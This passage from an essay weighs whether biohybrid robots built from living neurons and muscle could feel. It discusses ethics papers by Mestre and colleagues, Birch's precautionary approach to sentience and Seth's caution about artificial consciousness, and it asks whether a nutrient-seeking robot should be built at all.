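Several results pointing the same way would be stronger evidence than one, especially if they involved behaviour that nobody had trained or designed. For instance, the robot might learn to avoid a station where it had overheated, return there only when very short of sugar, and lose this pattern when researchers silenced a particular group of neurons. This would be good evidence of flexible regulation by living tissue, but much weaker evidence of feeling than the same behaviour in an iguana, because we have independent reasons to think that iguanas can feel.

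### Whether to build it

The people who build biohybrid robots have written little about this problem. For *Ethics and responsibility in biohybrid robotics research* (2024), Mestre, Astobiza and colleagues searched for publications on biohybrid devices and found 1,648. Only 11 mentioned ethics in the title, abstract or keywords, and only five of those were relevant. The team acknowledges that other papers may discuss ethics in the main text. Two of its members, Webster-Wood and Saif, work on such robots.

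Mestre and colleagues divide the ethical issues into three groups: how the robots interact with people and the environment, what happens when they become part of a human body, and whether they could acquire moral status, for instance by becoming conscious. They call for governance with democratic oversight, and for ethicists, lawyers and the public to help write the guidelines.

Mestre and Astakhov (2026), in *Biohybrid robotics and the case for boundary ethics*, recommend giving these robots graded moral consideration, so that a robot could count as something between a mere tool and the equal of an animal. Both also contributed to a policy note that calls existing regulations fragmented and argues for new ones before applications arrive. Graded consideration seems sensible for machines that are partly alive, but regulators would still have to decide what raises a robot's grade, and the tests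 above wouldn't settle that.

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that we should take precautions once there is a realistic, evidence-based possibility that something is sentient, meaning able to have good or bad experiences. The precautions should be proportionate to the risk, and he wants panels of ordinary citizens to help decide what is proportionate. For brain organoids, he suggests treating a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles as a warning sign. The nutrient-seeking robot wouldn't have such a brainstem. But Birch also has a category for systems that don't yet qualify and that scientists should investigate as a priority, and a robot whose neurons acted on their own shortage of food might well belong in it.

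Seth thinks nobody should pursue artificial consciousness for its own sake, because a conscious machine might suffer and we might not recognise its suffering. He notes that some people want a moratorium on research that might produce artificial experience. He also recognises that some abilities we associate with consciousness, such as learning from a few examples, would be useful in a machine, and he suggests building them in ways that differ enough from biology to keep the risk low. Biohybrid engineers can't easily follow this suggestion, because their method is to build with living tissue.

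There is still a good case for continuing most of the research. Tetsuka and Hirano expect these robots to be useful in the near term mainly for controlled experiments on how nerves, muscles and electronics work together. The same tissue could help researchers study diseases that damage the connections between nerve and muscle. Any risk of suffering in a strip of muscle with a few motor neurons is surely smaller than in the live animals researchers might otherwise use. At present, the most obvious harm from many neuron cultures is to the rodents that provide the cells, which researchers can avoid by using human stem cells.

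Researchers could do this work without building a robot that starves when it fails. They could study sugar-sensing neurons, nerve-driven muscle and learning in separate systems, and ask for an independent review before combining them. If they did build the nutrient-seeking robot, they could add sugar automatically before the neurons came to harm. But the robot would then no longer depend on its own behaviour to survive, and that dependence was one of the features that made it worth testing.
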